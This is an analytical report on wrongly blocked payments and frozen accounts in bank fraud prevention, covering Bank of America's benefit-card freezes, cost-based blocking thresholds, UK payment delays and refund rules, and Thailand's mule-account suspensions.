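McClure had $229.31 in her account when the bank froze it. She was due about $660 every two weeks, or about $2,600 over 55 days. The bank refunded the stolen money two weeks before it lifted the freeze, so she could not spend the refund either. Moon said he spent about eleven hours on the phone over four days before he could report the theft. In all three cases, the refund came within a week of a lawsuit.

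The customers reported these losses themselves, and they are not findings by the court. Lawyers chose these people to represent a larger group, so their cases may be worse or clearer than most. The CFPB's findings are less detailed but cover more customers. The agency found that people went without their benefits for weeks and sometimes months. Some paid late fees and interest or missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. The agency did not say how many people suffered each kind of loss.

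### Blocks that customers could lift

On 18 March 2021, the bank replaced the freezes with what it called blocks. Customers still could not use a blocked card, but they could now get the block lifted by proving their identity directly to the bank. This reduced the harm of each wrong decision by giving customers a more practical way to regain access. It did not lower the filter's false positive rate, because the filter kept rejecting claims in the same way.

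The bank converted Koole's and Moon's freezes into blocks that day, but Koole waited another 18 days for access and Moon another 28. An identity check is a good way to detect an impostor, but it cannot show whether a genuine cardholder is lying about a withdrawal.

The bank relied on the filter for more than eight months, until a June court order in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred it from considering the filter's results in Californians' claims.

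A second case also concerned how customers could regain access to their accounts. In the summer of 2020, U.S. Bank adopted new rules for freezing unemployment benefit cards. According to CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association*, a summary of its 2023 order, the bank failed to give eligible customers an adequate way to prove their identity and regain access promptly. A bank can therefore break the law by mishandling wrong freezes, even if it had good reason to freeze suspicious accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* reports redress of $5.7 million and a penalty of $15 million. The CFPB ended the order early with its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025).

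In a separate *Consent Order* (2022), the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had improperly frozen customers' deposit accounts, so improper freezes are not limited to benefit cards.

### Penalties, redress and the order's status

Bank of America settled in July 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. It had to pay $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million under a parallel order from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks (OCC, 2022). The penalties also covered other failings, such as long waits on the phone, but they equal about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims, far more than the £20 a bank might budget for each wrong block.

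Under the CFPB order, the bank may not reject a claim or freeze an account solely because of an automated fraud filter's result. The ban applies to unemployment benefit cards, not to ordinary card payments. The bank may still use a filter as one piece of evidence, but staff must consider all the relevant information, including the bank's own records.

The redress gives customers the value of the transactions they had reported, plus a lump sum for the financial harm they suffered while their accounts stayed frozen or blocked. They can also submit evidence of larger losses to an independent administrator. The CFPB estimated in its press release *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* that the redress would total hundreds of millions of dollars.

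The OCC has since ended its order, as *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (Reg Report, 2026) and *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reported in June 2026. That does not prove the bank met every requirement, because the agency ends an order when a bank has complied, but also when the remaining requirements are out of date or have moved to a new order (OCC, 2026).

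The CFPB order runs until at least July 2027 unless the regulator ends it sooner. In late June 2026, the CFPB's case page, *Bank of America, N.A.*, showed no early termination.

The lawsuit continues as well. The bank asked the court to dismiss the claims, blaming "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history" (American Banker, *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*). It also asked the court to break up the group action, citing new evidence of benefit fraud (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*).

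In August 2026, the judge rejected most of Bank of America's request to dismiss. Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* says the bank must face trial on claims by more than 100,000 Californians. The ruling does not establish that the bank is liable. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*, by the customers' law firm Altshuler Berzon, quotes the judge as finding only "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank acted with malice or oppression.

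### The American unfairness test

The CFPB judged the filter under a general legal test for unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The first condition was easy to meet because the bank had wrongly rejected claims from tens of thousands of Californians and cut most of them off from their benefits.

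To show that customers could not reasonably avoid the injury, the CFPB relied on the difficulty of getting an account reopened through the state and on the bank's conflicting and delayed information. The option of receiving benefits by cheque does little to weaken that argument, because Californians choosing a card had no way of knowing that reporting a theft might freeze the account. Once the account was frozen, it was too late to avoid the injury.

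The third condition weighs the harm of false positives against the benefit of stopping fraud, but the CFPB dealt with it in one sentence. It concluded, without giving figures, that no benefits outweighed the injury. The conclusion is probably right, but other banks can't tell from it how much fraud prevention would have outweighed the injury.

In the lawsuit, the bank cited a state auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent benefit claims in California. That figure mostly concerns whether people were entitled to benefits at all, whereas the filter dealt with later reports of stolen money. A more relevant figure would be how much extra fraud the bank stopped by using the filter and freezes instead of something less harmful.

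Suppose a filter flags 1,000 refund claims for $1,000 each, of which 400 are false and 600 honest. Rejecting them all and freezing the accounts stops $400,000 of fraud. Each honest customer loses $300 to late fees and other costs, or $180,000 in total, even if they all eventually get their refunds. On these figures, the benefit seems to outweigh the harm.

Suppose staff could have investigated every claim promptly for $40 each, caught 350 of the 400 false ones, and left honest customers with no extra costs. Compared with this, the filter stops only $50,000 more fraud and saves $40,000 in staff costs. That $90,000 benefit does not outweigh the $180,000 of harm. Part of the benefit might not even count under the test, because it goes first to the bank and matters only if it benefits consumers or competition.

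Bank of America meant to freeze accounts when the filter rejected claims, but from 4 October to 2 December 2020 the filter rejected claims and, by mistake, the accounts did not freeze. Comparing fraud in those weeks with fraud after the bank froze the accounts in mid-December might have shown how much freezing reduced fraud beyond rejecting claims alone. The CFPB order does not include this comparison, which would be rough because criminals may have changed their methods in between.

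Customers do benefit from fraud monitoring. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a survey of card fraud victims, found that many wanted their bank to tell them about unusual activity. However, victims may value monitoring more than other customers do. Their answers are good support for alerts but little evidence of whether they would accept a freeze.

### A single cost for every wrong block

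The unfairness test and the formula for setting a threshold both weigh harm against benefit, but they handle unequal harm very differently. Suppose a bank wrongly blocks 1,000 payments or accounts. In 990 cases, it declines a purchase and causes the customer £5 worth of inconvenience. In the other ten, it freezes an account and the customer loses £5,000. The average loss is about £55.

If a missed fraud costs £500, using the average cost of £55 for both actions gives a threshold of about 10%. Using their separate costs gives a threshold of 1% for declining a purchase and 91% for freezing an account. A bank that used the average would therefore decline too few risky purchases and freeze far too many accounts. If a thief could empty an account of £5,000, the threshold for a freeze would fall to 50%, which is still five times the threshold based on the average.

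Even setting a separate cost for each action may not be enough, because the cost of a freeze depends on how long it lasts. Suppose £980 is at risk. If the bank clears the freeze within a day and it costs the customer £20, freezing the account is worthwhile once the chance of fraud reaches 2%. If the same freeze is likely to last a month and cost £2,000, the chance of fraud must reach 67%. A bank with a slow complaints team should therefore freeze fewer accounts than one with a fast team, even if both use the same model.

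The CFPB's redress follows this logic more closely than a single cost does, because it pays for the rejected claim, adds a sum for the time without access, and allows for unusual losses such as an eviction. A bank could estimate its costs in the same three parts before choosing a threshold, instead of waiting for a regulator to do it afterwards.

The unfairness test can't set the threshold. It gives no way to choose between a false positive rate of 0.2% and one of 1%, and reasonable people could disagree about what makes an injury "substantial". The better approach is to use the test first to rule out actions that would leave customers without money or a practical way to get it back, and then use the formula for the rest.

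### How customers react to a false decline

Most published figures on how customers react to a false decline come from companies that sell fraud prevention or from trade publications that repeat their research. These sources have an interest in making false declines look expensive, and they mostly measure lost business rather than hardship for customers.

Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives* is a frequently cited November 2014 survey of 3,200 Americans. In it, 15% of cardholders said they had had at least one payment declined over suspected fraud in the past year. After a decline, 26% of them used the merchant less and 32% stopped shopping there. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to merchants, sponsored the survey. Only about 480 respondents would have had a payment declined, so the margin of error on the 32% is about four percentage points, before allowing for people who misremember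 why they stopped using a shop.

In a later study from the same firm, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, Marchini (2018) gives a much lower estimate of 6.7% of consumers affected by false positives in 2017. False declines may have become less common, or the two studies may have counted different things. Either way, a bank should not base its plans on the 15% figure.

Card records, which are better evidence than customers' memories, show that average monthly spending on a card falls by 15% over the six months after two or more false declines, according to ABA Banking Journal. But false declines often happen when people are spending more than usual, such as on holiday or while furnishing a home. Their spending would have fallen anyway, so the declines may have caused only part of the drop.

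Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) claims that customers whose card is declined more than three times are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. The figure comes from marketing material and covers declines in general, so some of those customers may have stopped using the card because they had run out of credit.

Even a real fall in spending may cost a bank very little. Customers spend about $850 a month on cards with no false declines, according to research by the payments company Fiserv cited in American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*. If the full 15% fall applied to such a card, spending would drop by about $128 a month. At a typical fee of 1.75%, the bank would lose $2.23 a month, or about $13 over six months. The bank's lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of the customer's loss, especially since a customer who depends on the account may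 have to keep using it.

The same problem affects academic work. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) assumes that the bank loses its 1.75% fee on half of wrongly declined sales. Wrongly declining a $100 payment therefore costs the bank 87.5 cents on average. If missing a $100 fraud costs the full $100, the bank minimizes its losses by declining payments above a fraud probability of less than 1%. The one-half share was not measured, and the calculation includes nothing for the customer's time or trouble.

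American Banker notes that after a decline, many customers try other cards until one works. The first bank loses the sale, but the customer may lose only a few seconds. A customer with only one card loses the purchase, yet both declines look the same in the bank's records.

### Which customers get wrongly blocked

There is even less evidence on differences between groups. The best research so far is the simulations of account applications described earlier, which found large gaps between age groups. Those results are a good reason to look for similar gaps in payments, but they do not show how large any such gaps are.

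FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* reports that the highest-spending 20% of card accounts made up about 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments. The same accounts made up 70% of all spending, so each dollar of their genuine spending was only about 1.3 times as likely to be declined as a dollar from other accounts.

FICO, which sells fraud models to banks, presents this as a reason to look after high spenders. That may be good commercial advice, but it could draw attention away from the customers who suffer most. A declined $2,000 hotel booking counts 100 times as much in these figures as a declined $20 grocery payment, though a person whose only card fails at the supermarket may be worse off.

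*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) tested whether Daredevil, software that asks customers with suspicious payments to verify their card on their phone, was unfair to people with slow, cheap phones. The check has to process images, so it might wrongly block these customers. Over three months, Daredevil checked 12,474 suspicious payments for a large international app and blocked 4,862 of them. The phones it blocked processed an average of 1.94 frames a second, compared with 1.84 for those it passed, so there was no sign that it blocked slower phones more often.

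That is encouraging but incomplete. The app did not share its data on false positives, so the test could not show whether honest people with slow phones had more trouble than those with fast ones. Averages could also hide a small group of very slow phones that failed every time. The reported false negative rate of 0.16% is the share of passed payments that customers later disputed (12 of 7,612), not the share of fraud that the software missed.

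A bank could use random releases or customer confirmations to check whether the share of wrong blocks differs between groups, but it would need a bigger sample than for an overall estimate. If one group accounted for a tenth of the 135 payments that the invented bank released in a day, the bank would have only 13 or 14 results for that group. The margin of error on the group's share of wrong blocks would be about 23 percentage points, compared with seven for customers as a whole, so the bank could miss even a large difference. To detect one, it would have to sample small groups more heavily or collect results for longer.

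## Delays, extra checks and partial holds in place of a block

A bank that can only approve or decline a payment has to turn away more honest customers to stop more fraud. A third option, such as asking the customer to confirm the payment in an app, eases that trade-off because most honest customers pass the check and many thieves fail it.

### Three actions for a £500 payment

Consider a £500 payment at a bank that would lose the full amount if it approved a fraud. Wrongly declining the payment costs £20. A challenge costs a genuine customer £2 in time and annoyance, and it stops 80% of fraud. These figures are only illustrative. If the bank can only approve or decline, it declines when the probability of fraud, p, is above 20 ÷ 520, or 3.8%. The challenge adds a third expected cost to compare:

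| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Approve | £500 × p |
| Challenge | £2 × (1 − p) + £100 × p |
| Decline | £20 × (1 − p) |

The £100 is there because one fraud in five gets past the challenge and costs £500. Approving and challenging cost the same when:

500p = 2(1 − p) + 100p, so p = 2 ÷ 402, or 0.5%

Challenging and declining cost the same when:

2(1 − p) + 100p = 20(1 − p), so p = 18 ÷ 118, or 15.3%

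The bank therefore approves payments below 0.5%, challenges those between 0.5% and 15.3%, and declines those above that. It used to approve payments between 0.5% and 3.8%, which now get a check, and decline those between 3.8% and 15.3%, which now have a chance to go through. At 3.8%, approving and declining both cost £19.23 on average, while a challenge costs £5.77.

When a bank replaces some blocks with extra checks, it refuses fewer honest customers but may inconvenience more of them. Counting only declines as false positives would miss that inconvenience, so the bank should count checks on genuine customers separately.

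The invented bank could challenge the 8,142 daily payments that score between its two thresholds and keep blocking everything above threshold A. The challenges would stop 120 of the 150 frauds in that range and cost 7,992 honest customers £2 each. That is about £133 for each extra fraud stopped, so the challenges would save money if a missed fraud cost more than that. A missed fraud would have to cost more than about £300 for sending the same payments to skilled analysts to save money, and more than about £1,066 for lowering the blocking threshold to B to do so.

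The £2 cost applies only if every honest customer passes the challenge. If 5% fail, perhaps because their phone is flat, and each failure costs another £20, the average cost of a challenge rises to £3. The bank would then challenge payments with a fraud risk between 0.7% and 14.5%, so a few failures barely change the thresholds. They matter far more to the customers who fail, especially if the same people fail every time.

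### When a scammer coaches the customer

A challenge works best against a thief who has stolen card details but not the customer's phone. It is much weaker against an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The victim will confirm the payment, and the criminal may warn them to expect questions and give them the answers.

The table repeats the £500 calculation for less effective challenges.

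| Share of fraud the challenge stops | Approve below | Decline above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

If a challenge stops only 10% of fraud, it is not the cheapest action for any payment. In general, a challenge is worth using only if the share of fraud it stops is larger than its cost divided by the cost of a wrong decline, which here is £2 ÷ £20, or 10%.

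A bank that doesn't notice the coaching will keep challenging payments it should decline. For a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, the bank expects a challenge to cost £11.80. If the challenge really stops only 20% of fraud, the cost is £41.80, more than twice the £18 cost of declining.

An average can also hide how few scams a challenge stops. Suppose four in five frauds involve stolen details and the rest are scams. A challenge that stops 95% of the frauds involving stolen details but only 20% of the scams stops 80% of fraud overall. The bank should use the 20% figure for payments that look like scams, such as a large first transfer to a new payee from the customer's usual phone.

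Published totals are of little help in estimating these shares. UK Finance (2026) says that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. That figure covers all of the banks' controls, including outright declines, and excludes scams in which the victim authorised the payment.

### Holds, partial holds and freezes

A hold gives staff time to phone the customer or contact the recipient's bank. If nobody makes enquiries, it only postpones the decision. Reviewing all 8,142 payments would take 170 analysts, so the invented bank would do better to challenge most of them and hold the few that resemble scams. Holding 500 a day would take about ten analysts.

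A partial hold stops only the sum under suspicion and leaves the rest of the account working.

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Speed of release | Fraud it can stop | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Almost completely | Seconds or minutes | Thieves without the customer's phone, but few coached scams | Help for customers who fail |
| Hold on a payment | Yes, unless the payment was urgent | Hours or days | Coached scams too, if enquiries reveal them | Enquiries about each payment |
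| Partial hold | Largely, if the customer can manage without the sum | Hours or days | Onward movement of the suspect sum only | Tracing the sum and checking the customer |
| Freeze | Poorly, once bills or wages are affected | Minutes to months | All payments out of the account | Identity checks, appeals and complaints |

The choice between a partial hold and a freeze depends heavily on how quickly the bank lifts the freeze. For example, an account might contain £2,000, of which £100 came from a suspected criminal. If the owner is also a criminal, a freeze saves £2,000 and a partial hold saves £100. If the owner is honest, a partial hold costs them £5 and a freeze that the bank lifts quickly costs them £200. On these figures, the bank should hold the £100 when the chance that the owner is a criminal is between 4.8% and 9.3%, and freeze the account when the chance is higher. If the freeze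 would last a month and cost an honest owner £2,000, the partial hold would be the better choice from 4.8% up to 51%.

### The UK power to delay a payment

UK banks normally have to credit the recipient's bank by the end of the business day after they receive a payment order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to wait until the end of the fourth business day after receipt if they suspect fraud, so an order that arrives on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday.

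The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions for delaying a payment. The power to delay covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer authorised. It does not cover card payments that a shop initiates, such as contactless purchases.

By the end of the business day after it receives the order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The FCA says these grounds need an objective factual basis, which means more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, and at first only gives the bank a reason to enquire further. The bank can consider the results from its fraud software, which it should calibrate to limit the effect on legitimate payments.

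This test differs from the cost formula, under which the bank in the £500 example should challenge a payment with a 1% chance of being fraudulent. A score that low would be a weak basis for a four-day delay unless the bank also had more specific evidence, such as a report about the recipient's account. The bank doesn't need the new power for a quick check in its app or for a hold that ends within the ordinary time limit.

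The bank may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and decide whether to make the payment. Once it decides to pay, it must do so at once instead of waiting for the fourth day. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs, by the end of the business day after it received the order. This duty doesn't apply if telling the customer would be unlawful or the bank has come to suspect the customer of taking part in the fraud. The FCA adds that banks will probably need staff who can answer customers' questions in real time, so a delay creates work even when software selects the payment.

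The bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, even if it never makes the payment. It does not have to cover wider losses. If a delay causes a £25 late fee and the customer also misses a £1,000 gain on an investment, the bank owes only the £25. A bank that counts only what it must pay will therefore delay too many payments.

Parliament gave banks the extra time mainly to deal with victims who trust the criminal. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes a Treasury minister's hope that the extra time would help "break the fraudster's spell". Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that a victim whose bank refuses the payment may send the money through another bank. The final guidance confirms that the rules do not prevent a bank from trying to talk the customer out of the payment.

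### What is known about wrong delays in the UK

A hold is easier to evaluate than a block because, if the bank releases the payment, it can see whether the customer later reports a fraud. The FCA expects banks to record their grounds for suspicion, the length of each delay, the value of the payment, whether they completed or refused it, and whether they had identified the customer as vulnerable. These records would help in evaluating holds, but a completed payment does not prove that the delay was wrong, because the bank may have released a scam it failed to recognise.

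Some respondents asked the FCA to collect figures on correct and mistaken delays. The FCA planned to gather data through its existing supervision of firms before consulting on a permanent system. The best public evidence so far, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), does not include such figures. Payment firms told the evaluators that they had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But the firms did not supply comparable data on how many payments they held, how many of those were genuine or how long payments took.

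Frontier Economics reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles customers' disputes with firms, received relatively few complaints about delays. This is only weak evidence that the delays caused few problems, because few people complain to an ombudsman about a payment that arrives two days late. One firm said, without giving figures, that it held more payments at first but later resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine payments.

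Losses from comparable scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026). The evaluation attributes much of that fall to new rules on reimbursing victims. The delay power appears to have been outside its scope, so the figure doesn't measure how much fraud the delays stopped. Meanwhile, losses from scams involving payments abroad, which the power doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year.

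Wrong delays probably affect some customers more than others. One firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrates its checks on customers it considers likely victims, including older people with large balances who are not confident with technology. If those customers are at higher risk, this is a sensible use of checks, but their legitimate payments will also be delayed more often. Another firm worried about businesses, because delaying a large payment can stop a company from paying its staff.

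### Thailand's frozen merchants

The UK power stops money before it leaves the victim's account. In 2025, Thailand tried to recover money that had already moved, tracing it through mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen funds. In September, police and banks widened their tracing. The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025) reports that this led to more suspensions of accounts that had received transfers from mule accounts.

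The search was widened because victims took about 20 hours on average to realise what had happened and report it, according to Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of Thailand's central bank, in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). By then, criminals had moved the money and bought things with it, so a vendor who sold lunch to a criminal could end up in the money trail.

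Thai PBS World reported that small retailers complained of banks freezing their accounts with little or no warning. Daranee blamed some cases on police requests and others on banks' failure to update end-of-day balances. MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) reports that some customers were left with negative balances. Holding a specific sum could cause a negative balance if the customer had already spent the money.

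The harm soon spread to people whose accounts still worked, so a count of wrongly frozen accounts would understate it. Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, complaints filled social media and people queued at cash machines. Khaosod English pictured a satay vendor and a chicken rice shop refusing bank transfers, though market vendors in Surin province kept taking digital payments because most of their customers no longer carried cash. The central bank later confirmed that fear of freezes had caused unusually high cash withdrawals that month and that payments had returned to normal by October, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

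The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) describes changes that the authorities announced on 15 September. Banks would suspend only the sum linked to fraud, for at most seven days unless police found evidence to justify a full seizure. Customers who contacted their bank and turned out to have no link to fraud would regain access within four hours to one working day, instead of the previous three to seven days. Banks would notify customers the same night. A system to release innocent customers automatically was due within a week.

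Wisit Wisitsora-at, the most senior civil servant at the digital economy ministry, said that the measure suspended only suspect sums and did not freeze accounts, but merchants described losing access to their whole accounts. Both could be true if banks applied the measure more broadly than the ministry intended.

A partial hold harms an honest merchant less than a freeze does, but it doesn't determine who finally bears the loss. If the authorities return the held money to the scam victim, the merchant isn't paid for what they sold. If they release it to the merchant, the victim bears the loss. A quick release helps the merchant only in the second case.

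### Three million accounts or 10,000 a week

Press reports gave a far larger total than the authorities did that month. Tomas reported in *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers' Accounts* (2025) that banks had frozen more than three million accounts. According to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025), Daranee said banks were flagging an average of 10,000 accounts a week in September. At that rate, flagging three million accounts would take almost six years.

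The larger number is almost certainly a running total for the whole campaign against mule accounts. In The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams*, the central bank's governor says the bank had "dealt with" over 2.8 million mule accounts but gives no period. *Stopping the getaway car*, a blog post by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reports three million suspensions in the first half of 2025. That would be about 115,000 a week, so either the pace fell sharply by September or the two figures count different things. Neither source supports a claim that three million online sellers lost access in one weekend.

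Later figures are closer to the weekly one. Thailand closed over 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, or about 9,000 a week, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). But closing an account is a later and more severe step than flagging one, so the match may be a coincidence.

These totals don't show how many account holders were honest. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September and released 11. The Nation reports that most of the others had a direct link to the money trail, but Pattaya Mail quotes Daranee blaming "verification limitations" for the low number. A direct link is also poor evidence of guilt, because a vendor who took payment from a criminal would have one.

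People who asked for help are also an unusual sample of suspended customers. Wisit said that more than 1,300 had contacted the hotline, but only 300 gave the information it needed, and officials released about 10% of those. That rate can't be used to work out what share of all suspended customers were criminals or were wrongly suspended.

### A tracing rule is not a model score

The September suspensions came mainly from a tracing rule, which works like a data match and checks whether stolen money reached an account. Tracing the money further has the same effect as lowering a threshold. If each account passes money to five others, tracing it for one step reaches five accounts, two steps reach a total of 30, and three steps reach 155. Accounts reached in later steps are more likely to belong to shops and other bystanders.

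Thailand's experience does not show how often a good learned model would have made the same mistake, because a model could also have checked whether an account had received many small lunchtime payments for years.

The country's later system for classifying accounts keeps the two kinds of evidence partly separate. MGR Online's *เคลียร์ปมร้อนอายัดบัญชี! ธปท.แจงเกณฑ์ปราบบัญชีม้า* reports the central bank's explanation of who can release which account:

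| Category | Why the account is suspended | Where the owner applies |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A victim has complained to police, who have established a link to the crime | Anti-Money Laundering Office |
| Dark grey | The same | Cyber police |
| Light grey | There is a victim, but no police complaint yet | Each bank with an account directly involved |
| Dark brown | A bank has detected abnormal behaviour, but there is no known victim | The bank that detected it |

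The dark brown category is the closest to a decision based on a model score, although the central bank doesn't say whether banks detect the behaviour with learned models, fixed rules or staff. Mistakes in this category may also be the hardest to disprove, since there may be no crime for the owner to deny. An owner with accounts at several banks can't always clear them all with one request.

### What changed after 2025

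Thailand's newer rules rely more on preventing mule accounts and blocking them early. On 17 December 2025 and 11 June 2026, the central bank ordered banks and payment firms to check new customers' identities more strictly, with a focus on mule accounts linked to online gambling, according to Tilleke & Gibbins (2026). Stricter checks at account opening can reduce later freezes, but they may turn away honest applicants.

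Draft criteria from August 2026 go much further. Thairath Online's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026) reports that once the authorities identify a mule account's owner, every bank would suspend all of that person's accounts and refuse to open new ones. Banks would also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim came forward. In September, the central bank and 11 financial-sector bodies agreed on a framework meant to speed up freezes and closures, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ธปท.ยกระดับเกมสกัด 'เงินเทา' สร้างคอขวดปิดทาง 'อาชญากรการเงิน'* (2026).

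These plans can be compatible with partial holds. A partial hold suits a merchant who received one suspect payment, while a full freeze suits someone who rents accounts to criminals and could use another bank. But mistaking the merchant for the account renter does much more harm under these plans, because the merchant loses every account at once. Freezing accounts before a victim reports could save money that would be gone 20 hours later, but banks would be acting on less evidence.

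The government acknowledged that the measures may affect innocent people and told them to call the hotline, after which the bank would review the account "promptly". That is vaguer than the four hours to one working day promised in 2025. There appear to be no public figures on how often banks met those times. In its explanation in MGR Online, the central bank also gave no release times and said that some accounts must stay suspended for deeper investigation.

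In Thailand, losses from scams in which victims sent the money themselves reportedly fell from a peak of 8.59 billion baht in the second quarter of 2024 to about 1.81 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Thailand introduced several measures during this period, so it is unclear from the fall how much the account suspensions contributed, or whether narrower tracing and quicker releases would have protected victims just as well.

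## What the law requires for missed fraud and for wrong blocks

The law largely determines how much each kind of error costs a bank, and so affects when the bank blocks a payment. In the UK and the EU, most of the evidence supports the view that payment law makes banks pay for missed fraud but protects wrongly blocked customers mainly through procedure, such as notices and reviews. But victims still bear some fraud losses in both systems, and customers can go to court to enforce their right to have valid payments carried out.

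### UK refunds for scam victims

Banks in the UK and the EU already had to refund most payments the customer did not authorise. Victims of authorised push payment scams, who send the money themselves, had weaker protection. In the UK, their refunds depended largely on a voluntary code until October 2024, when the rules became mandatory and made the sending and receiving firms share the cost, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The sending bank now refunds the victim and recovers half from the receiving bank.

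A bank doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, and it may deduct an excess of up to £100. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator reduced the limit from a planned £415,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The scheme excludes payments abroad and civil disputes, such as a dispute with a legitimate builder over poor work. A bank can also refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. It cannot use the negligence exception or deduct the excess if the customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

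The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which oversees the scheme, reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money they lost in qualifying scams. The refund rate was 89% in the first quarter of 2026. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

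A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) cites reimbursement rates from Frontier Economics' independent evaluation of 97% for claims within the scheme and 65% for scams overall, up from 54%. The regulator's 88% is lower than 97% partly because its total includes losses above the limit, the excess, and individual payments that did not qualify. The 65% is the best guide to how much victims still lose, since it also reflects scams outside the scheme. Victims therefore still bear about a third of losses, so UK banks do not pay for all missed fraud.

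### How refund duties lower the blocking threshold

A bank that counts only its own costs blocks a payment when the chance of fraud exceeds C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a wrong block and C_FN is the cost of a missed fraud. A refund duty raises C_FN and so lowers the threshold. The table shows the effect, ignoring the excess, for a £1,000 transfer if a wrong block costs the bank £20.

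| Share of the scam loss the bank bears | Cost of a missed fraud | Blocking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Never block |
| 25% | £250 | 7.4% |
| 50% | £500 | 3.8% |
| 100% | £1,000 | 2.0% |

A bank that bears half the loss may still block too many payments, because it also bears only part of the cost of a wrong block. Suppose a wrong block costs the customer £30 on top of the bank's £20. Counting everyone's costs, the threshold should be 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8%. At 3.8%, the bank would block some payments that would be better approved.

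The bank's threshold is right for everyone only if the bank bears the same share of the cost of missed fraud as of the cost of wrong blocks. Here it bears 40% of the cost of a wrong block, so making it bear 40% of the fraud loss would give the 4.8% threshold. If its liability for missed fraud rises above that share and its liability for wrong blocks stays the same, it will block too much. The UK rules probably improved the balance at banks that used to refund few victims, but they could have made it worse at banks that already refunded many.

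A small change in liability can lead a bank to block many more genuine payments. For the invented bank, threshold B is cheaper than threshold A when a missed fraud costs it more than about £1,066. If the average missed fraud is £2,400 and the law raises the bank's share of the loss from 40% to 50%, its cost per miss rises from £960 to £1,200. The bank then saves money by switching to threshold B, which blocks five times as many genuine payments.

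The excess and the limit make the incentive uneven. If a customer loses £120 in a scam and the sending bank deducts the full excess, it pays only £10 after the split, so its threshold is 67%. In a £200,000 scam, each bank pays £42,500 and the victim loses £115,000.

### Whether UK banks blocked more genuine payments

The formula predicts more wrong blocks, but there is little evidence to test this because firms did not give the evaluators comparable figures on how many genuine payments they stopped. Frontier Economics concluded that the refund duty was a significant reason firms strengthened their controls, though not the only one.

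The fall in scam losses also doesn't show whether firms blocked more honest customers. According to Which?, the number of scams fell by nearly 35,000, with the biggest reductions at firms that had the most fraud before the rules. This is good evidence that liability changed what those firms did. But a firm could have reduced fraud by lowering the threshold on its old model, which would block more honest customers, or by buying a better model, which need not. To tell which happened, the regulator would need the false positive rate before and after the change.

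The evaluation also covers only the first year. Frontier Economics could not draw conclusions about long-running scams that began after the change, because many victims had not reported them when it collected the data in December 2025.

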